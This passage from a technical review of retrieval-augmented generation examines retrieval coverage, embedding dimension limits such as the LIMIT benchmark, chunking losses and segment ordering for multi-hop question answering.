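| Top 25 | 44% | 70% | 38% | 50% |
| Top 50 | 58% | 72% | 56% | 58% |
| Top 100 | 64% | 74% | 58% | 58% |
| Top 200 | 90% | 78% | 68% | 70% |
| Evidence guaranteed | 100% | 82% | 68% | 80% |

At *k* = 10, the readers scored 22 to 36 points lower than with the guaranteed evidence. At *k* = 200, when the retrieved text was nearly as long as the guaranteed prompt, the difference was 4 points for GPT-5, 10 for Gemini 3 Flash and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. (A second round of runs that also required citations showed similar gaps at *k* = 10.)

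Banerjee and colleagues repeatedly point out that the experiment isn't a pool-matched comparison of RAG and full-context prompting. The search had to find the evidence among 609 articles, while the guaranteed prompt contained only 22 to 24, including all the right ones. Building such a prompt requires already knowing where the evidence is. Putting all 609 articles in the prompt would take about 1.2 million tokens, which exceeds the million-token windows of today's strongest models. The gap therefore measures how much worse an imperfect search does than a perfect choice of articles, not how full-context prompting would do on this collection. The researchers left a pool-matched version, which would search only the 22 to 24 articles in each guaranteed prompt, for future work.

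The sample is also small. With 50 questions, a measured accuracy of 60% could reflect a true value anywhere from about 46% to 74%. The 2-point differences between neighboring rows amount to one question each and mean very little, though the overall rise with *k* is too large and consistent to be chance. The sample also differs somewhat from the full set, with all-evidence coverage at *k* = 10 of 28%, compared with 19% for the full set.

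A larger run supports the main result. On 200 questions, three models with publicly available weights answered as follows:

| Reader | Top 10 | Top 200 | Evidence guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.5% | 67.5% | 75% |
| GLM-5.2 | 53% | 72.5% | 88% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 43.5% | 51% | 75.5% |

The margin of error is about 6 to 7 points, and the gap at *k* = 10 is 27.5 to 35. Nemotron gained little from going to 200 segments, even though its prompt then contained nearly all the evidence, so something other than missing evidence was limiting its performance.

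The claim in the paper's title, that retrieval rather than reading is the bottleneck, therefore depends on which model does the reading. Tang and Yang had found the same with older models. GPT-4 answered 56% of questions correctly from six retrieved segments and 89% when it received exactly the evidence. Llama 2 70B improved only from 28% to 32%, and Mixtral 8x7B from 32% to 36%. These differences are approximate because only the runs with retrieved segments included the unanswerable questions. Better retrieval would have done little for the two weaker models, which usually failed to combine the facts even when they had them.

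### Right answers from incomplete evidence

With the top four segments, GPT-5 answered 58% of the questions correctly, although only 14% of the questions had complete evidence. In a sample of 50, that's 29 correct answers and 7 questions with complete evidence, so GPT-5 correctly answered at least 22 of the 43 questions with incomplete evidence. It couldn't have done this if every fact counted as needed were necessary to answer the question.

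Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, studied this directly. They defined a prompt's context as sufficient if it contains enough information to give a definite answer, and had Gemini 1.5 Pro sort questions by that standard. (It agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 test cases.) When the context was insufficient, the leading models of the time still gave correct answers 35% to 62% of the time. Joren and colleagues read through such cases and found several causes, and most of them apply to MultiHop-RAG:

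- **Guessing.** A yes-or-no question gives even a blind guess about a 50% chance. About 64% of the answerable MultiHop-RAG questions are comparison or temporal questions, and so are 37 of the 50 in the sample.
- **Prior knowledge.** The reader may know the missing fact, or the whole answer, from training. Tang and Yang chose articles from late 2023 because the models they tested had earlier training cutoffs. That protection has worn off, since newer models may have trained on the same news.
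- **Partial evidence.** The retrieved text may supply one link while the reader fills in the other. In one example, the context listed the actresses in a film, and the reader had to know which role one of them had played on television.

The test set also counts some redundant facts as needed. One MultiHop-RAG question asks which platform appears in three articles, about AI voice copying, "reaction" videos and the apps that young people use most at night. The answer is YouTube, and a reader with only one of the articles could probably guess it. An article outside the marked evidence may also report the same news, and the reader can use it even though the search gets no credit for finding it.

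GPT-4o mini can answer many questions in the Wikipedia-based test sets from prior knowledge. When Kang and Li gave it no documents, it got 23.9% of questions right on MuSiQue, 41.0% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 52.7% on HotpotQA. With one search and five passages, those figures rose to 41.2%, 65.9% and 79.9%.

Accuracy can therefore exceed all-evidence coverage, but coverage still limits how many answers the reader can fully support from the retrieved text, provided that the marked evidence is complete and every fact in it is necessary. That limit matters more than accuracy to someone searching private files, because the reader has no prior knowledge of them and a "yes" that is right by chance is no use.

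Incomplete evidence can also make a model too willing to answer. Joren and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without documents but only 52% with retrieved text. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of the extra answers were correct, but with insufficient context all the models often gave wrong answers instead of declining. Claude was more cautious than the others when the context was insufficient and also gave fewer correct answers. That caution might explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored only 24% with the top four segments in the later study, while GPT-5 scored 58%.

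### The cost of a larger *k*

Retrieving more segments helps up to a point, as the news results show, but the number needed can grow with the size of the collection. Banerjee and colleagues tested this with a modified version of NoLiMa. They hid sentences in book text of 10,000 to 1 million characters and treated each line as a segment. In the one-fact version, a hidden sentence might say that a character is vegan, and the question asks who can't eat fish. In the two-fact version, the question asks who can't eat brandade, and a second hidden sentence explains that brandade is a dish made from salt cod.

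For each length, they found the smallest *k* that would capture all the needed sentences for every question. The results are averages over three books:

| Length of text (characters) | Segments | *k* needed, one fact | *k* needed, two facts | Retrieved characters, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 66 | 2 | 10 | 1,956 |
| 100,000 | 584 | 10 | 92 | 20,567 |
| 500,000 | 2,852 | 48 | 444 | 99,519 |
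| 1,000,000 | 5,730 | 96 | 890 | 202,412 |

With two facts, the search needed about 15% or 16% of all the segments at each of these lengths. This would be expected if a fixed share of the text outscores the harder fact, because the number of segments ranked above it then grows in proportion to the collection. A top-10 search that works on a short document may therefore fail badly on a long one. At a million characters, full coverage means putting a fifth of the text in the prompt.

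These are worst-case figures, because the hardest question determines *k* for all the questions. NoLiMa also deliberately avoids shared words between question and evidence, so ordinary collections should be easier. On the news articles, 200 segments, about 3% of the total, were enough for 90% of the sampled questions.

Keyword search did no better than embeddings. On one of the three books, at a million characters, BM25 needed 1,061 segments to find two facts and embeddings needed 920. A reranker, a model that scores the question and each candidate segment as a pair, cut the number to 149 segments, or about 21,000 characters. That is still far more than the 2 segments it needed when the text was 10,000 characters long. For one-fact questions, it ranked the right sentence first at every length. Like Dury's reordering, the reranker can't recover what the first search leaves out, so that search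 must still return many segments.

A larger *k* also brings diminishing returns. Across the four test sets that Huang and colleagues used, ColBERTv2, a retriever that compares texts token by token, found every document needed for 47% of questions in its top ten results and for 58% in its top thirty.

Better coverage doesn't always lead to better answers, either. Kang and Li took 92 MuSiQue questions that a single search could answer and gave GPT-4o mini either the top five or the top ten passages. The share of questions with all the needed passages rose from 62% to 88%, but accuracy rose only from 62% to 63%. When they removed the distractors from the top ten, leaving only the needed passages, accuracy rose to 79.3%. In a similar test with 135 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, going from five passages to ten raised accuracy by 1.5 points, and removing the distractors from those ten added another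 12.6. The extra passages supplied missing facts but also added text that made those facts harder to use. GPT-4o mini is a small model from 2024, and the stronger readers in the news experiment did gain from a larger *k*. How much a reader benefits therefore probably depends on how well it copes with irrelevant text.

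## What a single vector per segment can represent

A larger *k* makes up for a poor ranking by giving the reader more text, but it would be better to fix the ranking. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether a large enough embedding model could put a whole evidence chain into the top few segments, or whether geometry rules this out. The question is whether a single vector of a given dimension (how many numbers it contains) can pick out any combination of segments a user might need.

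### Which sets a question vector can pick out

In RAG, the segments' vectors stay fixed, and each question is encoded as one new vector. A particular set of segments is retrieved only if every segment in the set scores higher against the question vector than every segment outside it.

Sometimes no question vector can rank all the needed segments above the others. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and a collection has four segments whose vectors point north, east, south and west. A question vector pointing northeast retrieves north and east as its top two, but no vector retrieves north and south together. Any vector that gives north a positive score gives south a negative one, and either east or west always scores at least zero, which ranks it above south. Only four of the six possible pairs can be retrieved. With three numbers per vector, the four segments can sit at the corners of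 a tetrahedron, and every pair can be retrieved.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many dimensions a collection needs if every set of *k* segments must be retrievable. In a 2026 revision they added a margin, so that small errors such as rounding can't change the result. All vectors have length 1, and the lowest score inside the set must exceed the highest score outside it by at least 2γ. Then

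$$d \;\geq\; \frac{\log\binom{n}{k}}{\log(1+1/\gamma)}$$

Here *d* is the dimension, *n* is the number of segments in the collection, *k* is the size of the set, γ is the margin, and $\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of different sets of that size.

The proof uses a ball-packing argument. For any two different sets, some segment *i* is only in the first and some segment *j* is only in the second. Segment *i* scores at least 2γ above *j* with the first set's question vector, and *j* scores at least 2γ above *i* with the second's, so the two question vectors must be at least 2γ apart. Balls of radius γ around all the question vectors therefore don't overlap, and they all fit inside one ball of radius 1 + γ. In *d* dimensions, that ball has room for at most $(1+1/\gamma)^d$ of them, so there can be at most that many sets.

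With γ = 0.1, each extra dimension multiplies the room by 11. A million segments form about 500 billion pairs. Eleven dimensions have room for 285 billion balls and twelve have room for 3.1 trillion, so retrieving every pair takes at least 12 dimensions. Weller and colleagues computed the minimum for larger sets too:

| Segments in the collection | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
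| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 | 1,354 |
| 1 million | 12 | 52 | 425 | 3,296 |
| 1 billion | 17 | 81 | 713 | 6,177 |

The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 dimensions, and web-scale search engines mostly use fewer than 1,000.

### Vectors without text, and the LIMIT test

These are minimums, and the real requirement could be much higher. To estimate it, Weller and colleagues worked without text. They created random vectors for *n* documents and for every possible pair of them, then adjusted the numbers directly until each pair's vector retrieved the right two documents. An embedding model has less freedom because it must compute its vectors from text. The researchers raised *n* until the method failed. It worked for up to 36 documents with 10 dimensions, 120 with 20, and 626 with 45. A curve fitted to these results predicts limits of about 4 million documents for 1,024 dimensions and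 250 million for 4,096, but both predictions extrapolate far beyond 45 dimensions.

They also built LIMIT, a test set of ordinary sentences. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people, each listing things the person likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes quokkas?" Exactly two profiles match each question. All the matches come from the same 46 profiles, and the questions cover nearly every possible pair of them. A smaller version contains only those 46 profiles.

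Weller and colleagues tested six leading single-vector models of 2025, along with BM25 and a multi-vector model. A multi-vector model stores a separate vector for each token instead of one for the whole text. To score a segment, it finds the best match in the segment for each of the question's vectors and adds up those matches:

$$\mathrm{score}(Q,P)=\sum_{\mathbf{q}\in Q}\;\max_{\mathbf{p}\in P}\;\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{p}$$

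where *Q* and *P* are the vectors of the question and the segment. The cost is storage. At 128 numbers per token, a 256-token segment takes up 32,768 numbers.

The table gives the percentage of the correct profiles that five of the systems found:

| System | Top 2 of 46 | Top 2 of 50,000 | Top 100 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding (4,096 dimensions) | 19.0 | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemini Embedding (3,072) | 33.7 | 1.6 | 10.0 |
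| Promptriever (4,096) | 54.3 | 3.0 | 18.9 |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 83.5 | 23.1 | 54.8 |
| BM25 | 97.8 | 85.7 | 93.6 |

BM25 behaves like a vector with one dimension per vocabulary word, and here the question and the answer share the word that matters. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small version's profiles with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89% and Qwen3's by 38.9%. They also gave Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 profiles and all 1,000 questions in one prompt, and it answered every question correctly. This was full-context prompting on a very small scale, without a question vector.

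### Low dimension may not be the barrier

Two groups replied in 2026 that dimension can't explain the LIMIT scores. S, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings*, pointed to an older mathematical result that 2*k* + 1 dimensions are enough to score any *k* documents above the rest, if the margin can be arbitrarily small. LIMIT has two relevant documents per question, so five dimensions are enough. To see why, suppose the documents are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and document *j* has the vector (1, *j*, *j*², *j*³, *j*⁴). The five entries of the question vector then act as coefficients, and the score is a fourth-degree polynomial in *j*. Such a polynomial can cross zero four times, so it can be positive at any two whole numbers and negative at all the others.

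This wouldn't work in practice because neighboring documents get almost identical vectors. For a collection of 50,000 documents, the known guarantee for the margin is below 10⁻²⁰, far too small for the precision of stored embeddings. A useful embedding needs a large margin in a moderate number of dimensions.

Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, showed that if every set of *k* segments in a collection of *n* must be retrievable, and *k* is much smaller than *n*, the best margin in any number of dimensions is about $1/(2\sqrt{k})$. A dimension proportional to *k* log(*n*/*k*) is both necessary and sufficient to get close to that margin. For a fixed *k*, the required dimension grows only logarithmically with the size of the collection, which helps explain how embeddings of about 1,000 numbers can search billions of items.

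Their result implies that the best possible margin for *k* = 100 is about 0.05. The table's figure of 425 is a correct lower bound, but no embedding of any length could reach the margin of 0.1 it assumes. Large sets still need long vectors. For *k* = 1,000 and a million segments, *k* log(*n*/*k*) is about 6,900, before multiplying by a constant that the proofs don't determine.

Bangachev and colleagues then repeated the free-vector experiment. Weller and colleagues had trained their vectors with InfoNCE, a standard objective that rewards scoring a correct document above the others, and Bangachev and colleagues got the same curve with it. But when they switched to a sigmoid objective, which treats each question-document pair as a separate yes-or-no decision, the vectors needed only slightly more than five dimensions, almost regardless of *n*. The extrapolated limits of 4 million and 250 million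 therefore mostly reflect the training objective rather than the geometry. Neither experiment used real text, so the sigmoid result doesn't show that an embedding model trained this way would do better.

LIMIT itself has a simple solution with a large margin. Each of the 46 profiles gets its own axis, and the other 49,954 share a 47th. A question vector halfway between two of the 46 axes scores 0.71 with both correct profiles and 0 with everything else. Models with thousands of dimensions have more than enough for this.

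### Why the models still fail on LIMIT

The arrangement above requires knowing the answers beforehand, but an embedding model has only the text. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) kept an embedding model's document vectors fixed and used the correct answers to calculate the best question vector they could find for each question. With Qwen3's vectors for the LIMIT documents, these question vectors found 100% of the correct profiles, while Qwen3's own question vectors found 1.5%. After further training on 700 of the questions, Qwen3 scored 100% on those 700 but 6.8% on the other 300.

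Wikum and colleagues found the same thing on most of the 20 datasets they tested, none of which were multi-hop. The ideal question vectors usually found over 95% of the needed documents, while the models' own vectors mostly found less than half. Part of that gap was inevitable because the ideal vectors were fitted to the answers. The results show that a suitable vector exists, but not that a model could work it out from the question.

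Single-vector models struggle on LIMIT partly because one vector has to summarize a long list. If a profile's vector were the average of 48 unrelated likes, scaled to length 1, its cosine with any one of them would be only about 0.14. Unrelated profiles score a little above or below zero by chance, and with 50,000 of them, many can outscore the right one. S and colleagues compared single-vector and multi-vector models in a simplified mathematical version of this problem. As the dimension grows, the chance that a random wrong document outscores the right one shrinks much faster for the multi-vector model, because each like keeps its own vector.

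The wording of the likes also affects retrieval. When S and colleagues replaced the likes in the profiles with dissimilar single-token nouns, the share of correct profiles that a multi-vector model ranked in its top two rose from 27% to 97%. A small single-vector model improved only from 0.75% to 2.15%, so confusing wording wasn't its main problem.

Researchers disagree about how much training can fix. Weller and colleagues trained a model on similar questions about other likes, and its top ten still contained at most 2.8% of the correct profiles. They concluded that unfamiliar text wasn't the cause. S and colleagues trained a different model on part of LIMIT and got about 40% on the rest, up from 1%. But their model got worse at ordinary web search: on MS MARCO, a standard set of web questions, the share of correct passages that appeared in its top 100 fell from 63% to 38%. The same training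 gave the multi-vector model a perfect score on LIMIT and lowered its MS MARCO score by about one point.

Longer vectors help real models somewhat. Killingback, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval*, found that retrieval performance follows a power law in the dimension. On the 46-profile version of LIMIT, going from 1,024 to 4,096 dimensions raised Promptriever's score from 38.0% to 54.3% but Qwen3's only from 17.8% to 19.0%.

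### Where several vectors beat one

A single vector is at a disadvantage on some kinds of question, however well the model is trained. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues proved this in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (August 2026) for questions that combine several conditions, each of which a document can meet in several ways. For example, a shopper might want a jacket that is black or cream, denim or satin, and suitable for the office or travel. In the family of cases they constructed, the dimension a single vector needs grows exponentially with the number of conditions, while the size of a multi-vector representation grows only as the sixth power of that number.

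Several vectors work because of how documents are scored. Each condition gets its own question vector. Taking the best match handles the "or", and adding up the matches handles the "and", so a document that fails one condition loses that part of its score.

The proof is consistent with the 2*k* + 1 result. It uses a collection with a document for every possible combination of attributes, so an astronomical number of documents match each question and 2*k* + 1 is astronomical too. The multi-vector construction is also impractical, because with just two conditions each vector has about 770 million numbers. An earlier proof in Jayaram's *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings* (2026) was about reproducing the multi-vector scores themselves. Agarwal and colleagues showed that a fairly short single vector still ranks the documents correctly in Jayaram's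 example.

They also built a shopping test, ANDOR, with 50,000 product descriptions and two correct products per question. One of the models they tested, Jina Embeddings v4, can produce either one vector per text or many, so the two approaches can be compared fairly directly. After they trained both versions together, the multi-vector version found about twice as many correct products in its top two as the single-vector version, and 62% more in its top 100. As they acknowledge, five dimensions would be enough in principle for a test with two correct answers per question, so the results reflect what models can learn rather than the exponential bound.

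### How much of this applies to multi-hop questions

The dimension bounds hardly restrict questions that need two to four facts. The formula of Weller and colleagues gives a minimum of 22 dimensions for every set of four segments from a million, at γ = 0.1. For the same sets, *k* log(*n*/*k*) is about 50, and for a billion segments it is about 77. Even if the unknown constant that multiplies these values is 10, the results are smaller than the embedding dimensions most systems use. Dimension could matter for questions with hundreds of relevant segments, such as a request for every contract that meets some condition.

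Real test sets also require far fewer combinations of documents than LIMIT does. Weller and colleagues counted the pairs of documents that are both relevant to the same question. These made up 8.5% of possible pairs in LIMIT and 0.0037% in HotpotQA.

Comparison questions come closest to the worst case, because someone could ask which of any two films came out first. If the vector's dimension were the main obstacle, these questions should be harder than questions with a bridge entity, but in Kumar's tests they were easier.

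Those questions lack information that extra dimensions can't supply. Suppose two companies have identical files except for one line, which names Ana as the manager of Project Heron at one company and Ben at the other. Both sets of files contain a segment about Ana's birthplace and another about Ben's. The question "Where was the manager of Project Heron born?" has the same vector at both companies, and so do the two birthplace segments. The search therefore ranks the birthplaces in the same order at both companies, which is wrong for one of them. This holds for vectors of any length, as long as each segment's vector depends only on that segment.

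Keyword search and multi-vector models have the same limit, since they also score a birthplace segment without information about who manages the project. Multi-vector search may help with other parts of a multi-hop question, such as matching a detail inside a long segment. But ColBERTv2, a multi-vector model, often missed part of the evidence in Huang and colleagues' tests.

VentureBeat's *New DeepMind study reveals a hidden bottleneck in vector search* quotes advice that a system has hit the geometric limit if it keeps retrieving only one of several needed documents. On multi-hop questions, a missing name produces the same result, so a better check is to put the name into the question and search again. If "Where was Ana born?" retrieves the right segment, the embedding could already represent the fact, and the original question lacked the name needed to find it.

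## What is lost when documents are cut up and concatenated

Adding a missing name to the search helps only if the right segment contains that name, and many segments don't. An encyclopedia article about Quentin Tarantino gives his full name at the top and then often uses only "he". If the article is cut between the name and the second fact, that fact becomes a segment that reads "He was born in Knoxville, Tennessee."

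In the toy example, that segment would be only about birthplaces, so its vector would be (0, 1, 0). Its cosine with "Where was Quentin Tarantino born?" would fall from 1.00 to 0.6. Every other segment that says "He was born in" some town would also score 0.6, so the search couldn't rank the right one above the others. Even if the right segment happened to reach the prompt, the reader couldn't identify who "he" was. Full-context prompting avoids this problem because the prompt also includes the top of the article.

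### What each step removes

Cutting up a document can separate a number from its unit or year, just as it can separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to. *Beyond Top-K* (2026) found that when a long financial document was cut into 800-character segments, 67.4% of the segments containing numbers didn't state the unit, so a reader couldn't tell thousands from millions. With 2,000-character segments, copying the table's header lines into each one reduced the share without a unit from 18.0% to 0.3%. But about 28% of the segments still had no year, whatever their size, because the document gave the year only once for a table that ran over many pages.

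Cutting also strips away facts about the document, such as its title, author, publisher and date. Many MultiHop-RAG questions ask what a particular newspaper reported, but a paragraph from the middle of an article rarely names the newspaper. Similarly, a reader can't use "The company cut its forecast last week" to work out the order of events without knowing when the article appeared.

Neighboring text is also lost. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) describes searches that return one or two segments from the middle of a long section but miss the definitions at its start and the conditions at its end. It also gives the example of a question about all types of leave, which may need separate sections on annual, sick and home leave.

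Finally, concatenation discards the original order. Plain RAG puts the highest-scoring segment first, so the end of a story can come before its beginning.

### A test of document identity

Banerjee and colleagues built a test set, QASPER-MP, to measure what happens when a question depends on knowing which document a passage comes from. It adapts QASPER, a set of questions about language-processing research papers for which experts marked the answers and supporting paragraphs. A question such as "What evaluation metrics were used?" is clear when asked about one paper but ambiguous when asked about several. The researchers combined each paper with ten others from the same field and added a short cue to each question. The cue was an author's surname in 24 of the 50 questions ("In Smith et al., ...") and two or three words from the title in the other 26 ("In the Winograd Schemas paper, ...").

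Unlike their news experiment, this one included a pool-matched comparison, in which both approaches started from the same 11 papers. For full-context prompting, the model received all 11 papers with their titles, abstracts and section headings. For RAG, the researchers embedded each paragraph by itself and retrieved the three closest to the question. They gave those paragraphs to the reader in two layouts:

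- The flat layout lists the paragraphs in rank order. A line before each one gives its rank and the title of its paper.
- The structured layout groups the paragraphs by paper, adds each paper's title and abstract, restores the original paragraph order and puts "..." where text is missing.

The reader therefore gets the titles in both layouts. The embeddings don't include them, so the search has to match "the Winograd Schemas paper" to paragraphs that may never mention Winograd schemas.

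GPT-5 graded each answer 0, 0.5 or 1. These are the average scores on the 38 questions that the papers do answer:

| Model | Structured RAG | Flat RAG | Full context | Full context's lead over the better RAG layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.566 | 0.474 | 0.697 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.539 | 0.500 | 0.671 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.539 | 0.487 | 0.658 | 0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.474 | 0.513 | 0.592 | 0.08 |
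| GPT-5 | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.605 | 0.05 |

Full-context prompting scored higher with all five models, but the test had only 38 questions, so a lead of 0.05 amounts to two questions and a lead of 0.13 to five. The five results also aren't independent, since every model answered the same questions from the same retrieved paragraphs. A larger run with three open-weight models and 150 answerable questions gave leads of 0.07, 0.16 and 0.24, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

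Three paragraphs is a very small *k*, though. The comparison used the same documents but prompts of different lengths, and retrieving more paragraphs might have narrowed the gap. The surname cues are also odd, because the full papers are laid out without an author line. To use "Smith et al.", a model would have to recognize the paper from its training or guess from the rest of the question. Those questions are probably weak evidence of what cutting removes.

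The structured layout beat the flat one for four of the five models, even though the retrieved paragraphs were the same. Some of that gain may come from the abstracts, which can contain the answer.

### Why the overall scores looked tied

The two approaches look much closer when averaged over all 50 questions. The other 12 questions have no answer in the paper they refer to, so the correct response is "Unanswerable". With the flat layout, the models gave that response to 24% to 40% of the answerable questions, compared with 13% to 18% for full-context prompting. If the search misses the right paragraph, the model gets three irrelevant ones and reasonably responds "Unanswerable", which loses a point on an answerable question but earns one on an unanswerable question.

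GPT-5 scored nearly the same overall with full papers (24 out of 50, or 0.48) as with the flat layout (23 out of 50, or 0.46). With full papers, it earned more points on the answerable questions (23 out of 38, compared with 19) but fewer on the unanswerable ones (1 out of 12, compared with 4). Claude Sonnet 4.5's overall scores were also close, at 0.60 with full papers and 0.59 with the flat layout.

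Banerjee and colleagues describe the overall scores as roughly tied for every model, but Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.65 with full papers and 0.50 with the flat layout. Full-context prompting refuses less often than retrieval, so someone who needs a system to admit when a paper doesn't contain the answer might reasonably prefer retrieval. But a refusal caused by a failed search doesn't show whether the answer exists.

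### Rank order or original order

Restoring the original order is easy, because a program only has to record where each segment came from. Laitenberger, Manning and Liu (2025) tested this on questions about single long documents in *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models*. They cut each document into segments of up to 100 tokens and retrieved the segments closest to the question until they filled a fixed token budget. They then compared keeping those segments in rank order with sorting them back into document order.

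They also tested two more elaborate systems. RAPTOR groups related segments, has a language model summarize each group, repeats this to build a tree of summaries, and searches the whole tree. ReadAgent divides a document into pages, writes a short summary of each, and lets the model choose which pages to reread in full.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers by GPT-4o on 229 multiple-choice questions about documents that average 184,000 tokens:

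| Token budget | Rank order | Original order | RAPTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 76.2 | 75.6 | 73.8 |
| 5,000 | 82.6 | 85.9 | 79.0 |
| 10,000 | 86.0 | 90.0 | 82.4 |
| 20,000 | 86.9 | 91.4 | 84.4 |
| 30,000 | 87.8 | 93.1 | 85.0 |
| 40,000 | 86.6 | 91.9 | 85.9 |

At 1,500 tokens, keeping the segments in their original order made no real difference, probably because about 15 short segments from a long document have few connections to preserve. At 30,000 tokens, it added 5.3 points. The simple method beat ReadAgent, which scored 90.3% and used far more tokens, an average of 86,000 per question.

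A second test set, with documents of 2,000 to 8,000 tokens, better isolates the effect of order. A budget of 8,000 tokens covers nearly the whole document, so all three versions of the prompt contain almost the same text. GPT-4o scored 91.2% with the intact document, 90.4% with segments in their original order and 85.9% with segments in rank order. Shuffling the segments lowered the score by about five points.

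Laitenberger and colleagues point out that these tests all used single documents. Multi-hop evidence often comes from several documents, which have no natural order among themselves. A system can still keep each document's segments together and in their original order, as the structured layout in QASPER-MP does.

Rank order has the advantage of putting the likeliest evidence first. Banerjee and colleagues used a reranker to reorder the segments that an embedding search had retrieved from their modified NoLiMa texts, without adding or removing any. Averaged over four models and five prompt lengths, accuracy rose from 71% to 86%. Each combination of model and length had only eight questions, so the size of the gain is very uncertain, but 15 of the 20 combinations improved and only 2 got worse. The hidden sentences in those texts are unrelated to the surrounding story, so there was little continuity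 to lose. *Rank4Gen* (2026) also found that reordering documents can change accuracy substantially even when every document is relevant.

The original order is probably the better default for long passages from one document, where each part depends on what came before. For a set of unrelated facts, the order given by a good reranker may work better.

### Why adding segments stops helping

Lower-ranked segments are less likely to contain a needed fact, but they still take up space and can mislead the reader. On Kang and Li's one-step MuSiQue questions, going from five passages to ten gave the reader complete evidence far more often but produced only one more correct answer out of 92.

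Their runs without distractors explain this. When the reader got only the needed passages, accuracy was 0.663 for the top five and 0.793 for the top ten, so the evidence in the extra five passages added 13 points. But the loss from distractors grew by 12 points, from 4.3 to 16.3, which canceled nearly all of that gain. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the extra evidence raised accuracy by 7.4 points and the extra distractors lowered it by 5.9.

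No real system can filter perfectly, since that requires knowing in advance which passages contain the evidence. Kang and Li trained a small model to judge whether each of ten retrieved passages is relevant, and used it inside their multi-step system. It raised accuracy by 2.3 points on MuSiQue, 3.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 5.3 on HotpotQA, compared with giving the reader model the top five passages unfiltered. With 300 questions per set, only the HotpotQA gain was clearly more than chance.

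Retrieved distractors are particularly harmful because similarity search selects text that resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that distractors more similar to the question lowered accuracy more and made models reason for longer. For a question about where a director was born, a similarity search returns the birthplaces of other directors.

Missing evidence still reduces accuracy more than extra text does. *Locating Failure in Multi-Page Visually Rich Document Understanding Systems* (2026) tested this on documents with many tables and images. Removing a single needed page cut accuracy from 39.2% to between 15.9% and 18.5%. Adding unneeded pages to a complete set lowered it more gradually, from 54.4% to 43.2% for one small model and from 46.1% to 31.4% for another.

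The best amount of text to provide depends on the model. GPT-4o mini did best with 10,000 tokens in the original order, and GPT-4o with 30,000, in the tests by Laitenberger and colleagues on the very long documents. Bennani (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, found that quality fell beyond about 2,500 tokens with an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 was still improving at 200 segments in the news experiment, so a *k* chosen for an older model is probably too small for a newer one.

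### Choosing the size of a segment

Longer segments are the most obvious way to keep a pronoun with its name, but they make the search less precise. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) attributes this to averaging over a segment's sentences, which also hides a single liked item in LIMIT's long profiles. If one sentence matches the question perfectly and the others are unrelated, a segment of *n* sentences has a cosine similarity of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ with the question, which is 0.5 for four sentences and 0.25 for sixteen. Very short segments split an answer that runs over several sentences into pieces, none of which scores well.

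Studies have not found a single best segment size. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) compared segments of 64 to 2,048 tokens and found almost no difference averaged over all questions. Results were best at 128 tokens for exam-style factual questions but kept improving up to 2,048 for scientific questions.

In *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a method in which a language model rewrites each document as a list of factual statements, each indexed separately. In searches over whole collections, this method scored 15% to 27% below indexing ordinary paragraphs. Paragraphs were the best choice for three of the four embedding models, and fixed blocks of 256 tokens were close behind.

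They also tested a method in which a language model decides where the topic changes. It beat splitting at paragraphs by about 20% at finding a passage within one book, but not at searching a collection. It processed about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for splitting at paragraphs. Overlapping the segments, a common precaution, had no measurable benefit in Bennani's tests.

A system can also search small segments and give the reader larger ones. *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* describes a system that searches segments of about 320 tokens but passes on the surrounding block of up to 3,500 tokens. This restores neighboring text but also adds distractors. In *EAR* (2026), expanding segments this way gave two of the models their best accuracy when the search returned three results. With eight results, it did worse than plain segments for two models, though the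 differences could be due to chance.

### Putting the context back

The simplest way to preserve which document a segment came from is to add the document's title to every segment before embedding it. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 200 QASPER-MP questions, retrieving the top ten paragraphs from 281 papers and leaving the reader's prompts unchanged. All-evidence coverage rose from 43.5% to 61.0%. On the answerable questions, GPT-5's score rose from 0.473 to 0.607, and four other models gained between 0.03 and 0.13.

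Full-context prompting was still ahead by 0.04 to 0.15. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to lost context around the retrieved paragraphs. But full-context prompting had only 11 papers to read, always including the right one, while the search had 281 and still missed some evidence for 39% of the questions. Those misses could account for much of the gap. Titles can't help with a question that identifies its paper only by an author's surname. Adding authors' names might, but the researchers didn't test that.

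A document's title doesn't show what a segment's pronouns refer to or supply a missing year. According to *CRAwLeR* (2026), Anthropic's Contextual Retrieval gives a language model the whole document and one segment and asks for a short explanation, usually 50 to 100 tokens, of where the segment fits. The system attaches this text to the segment before embedding it and building a keyword index. This takes one language model call per segment in the collection.

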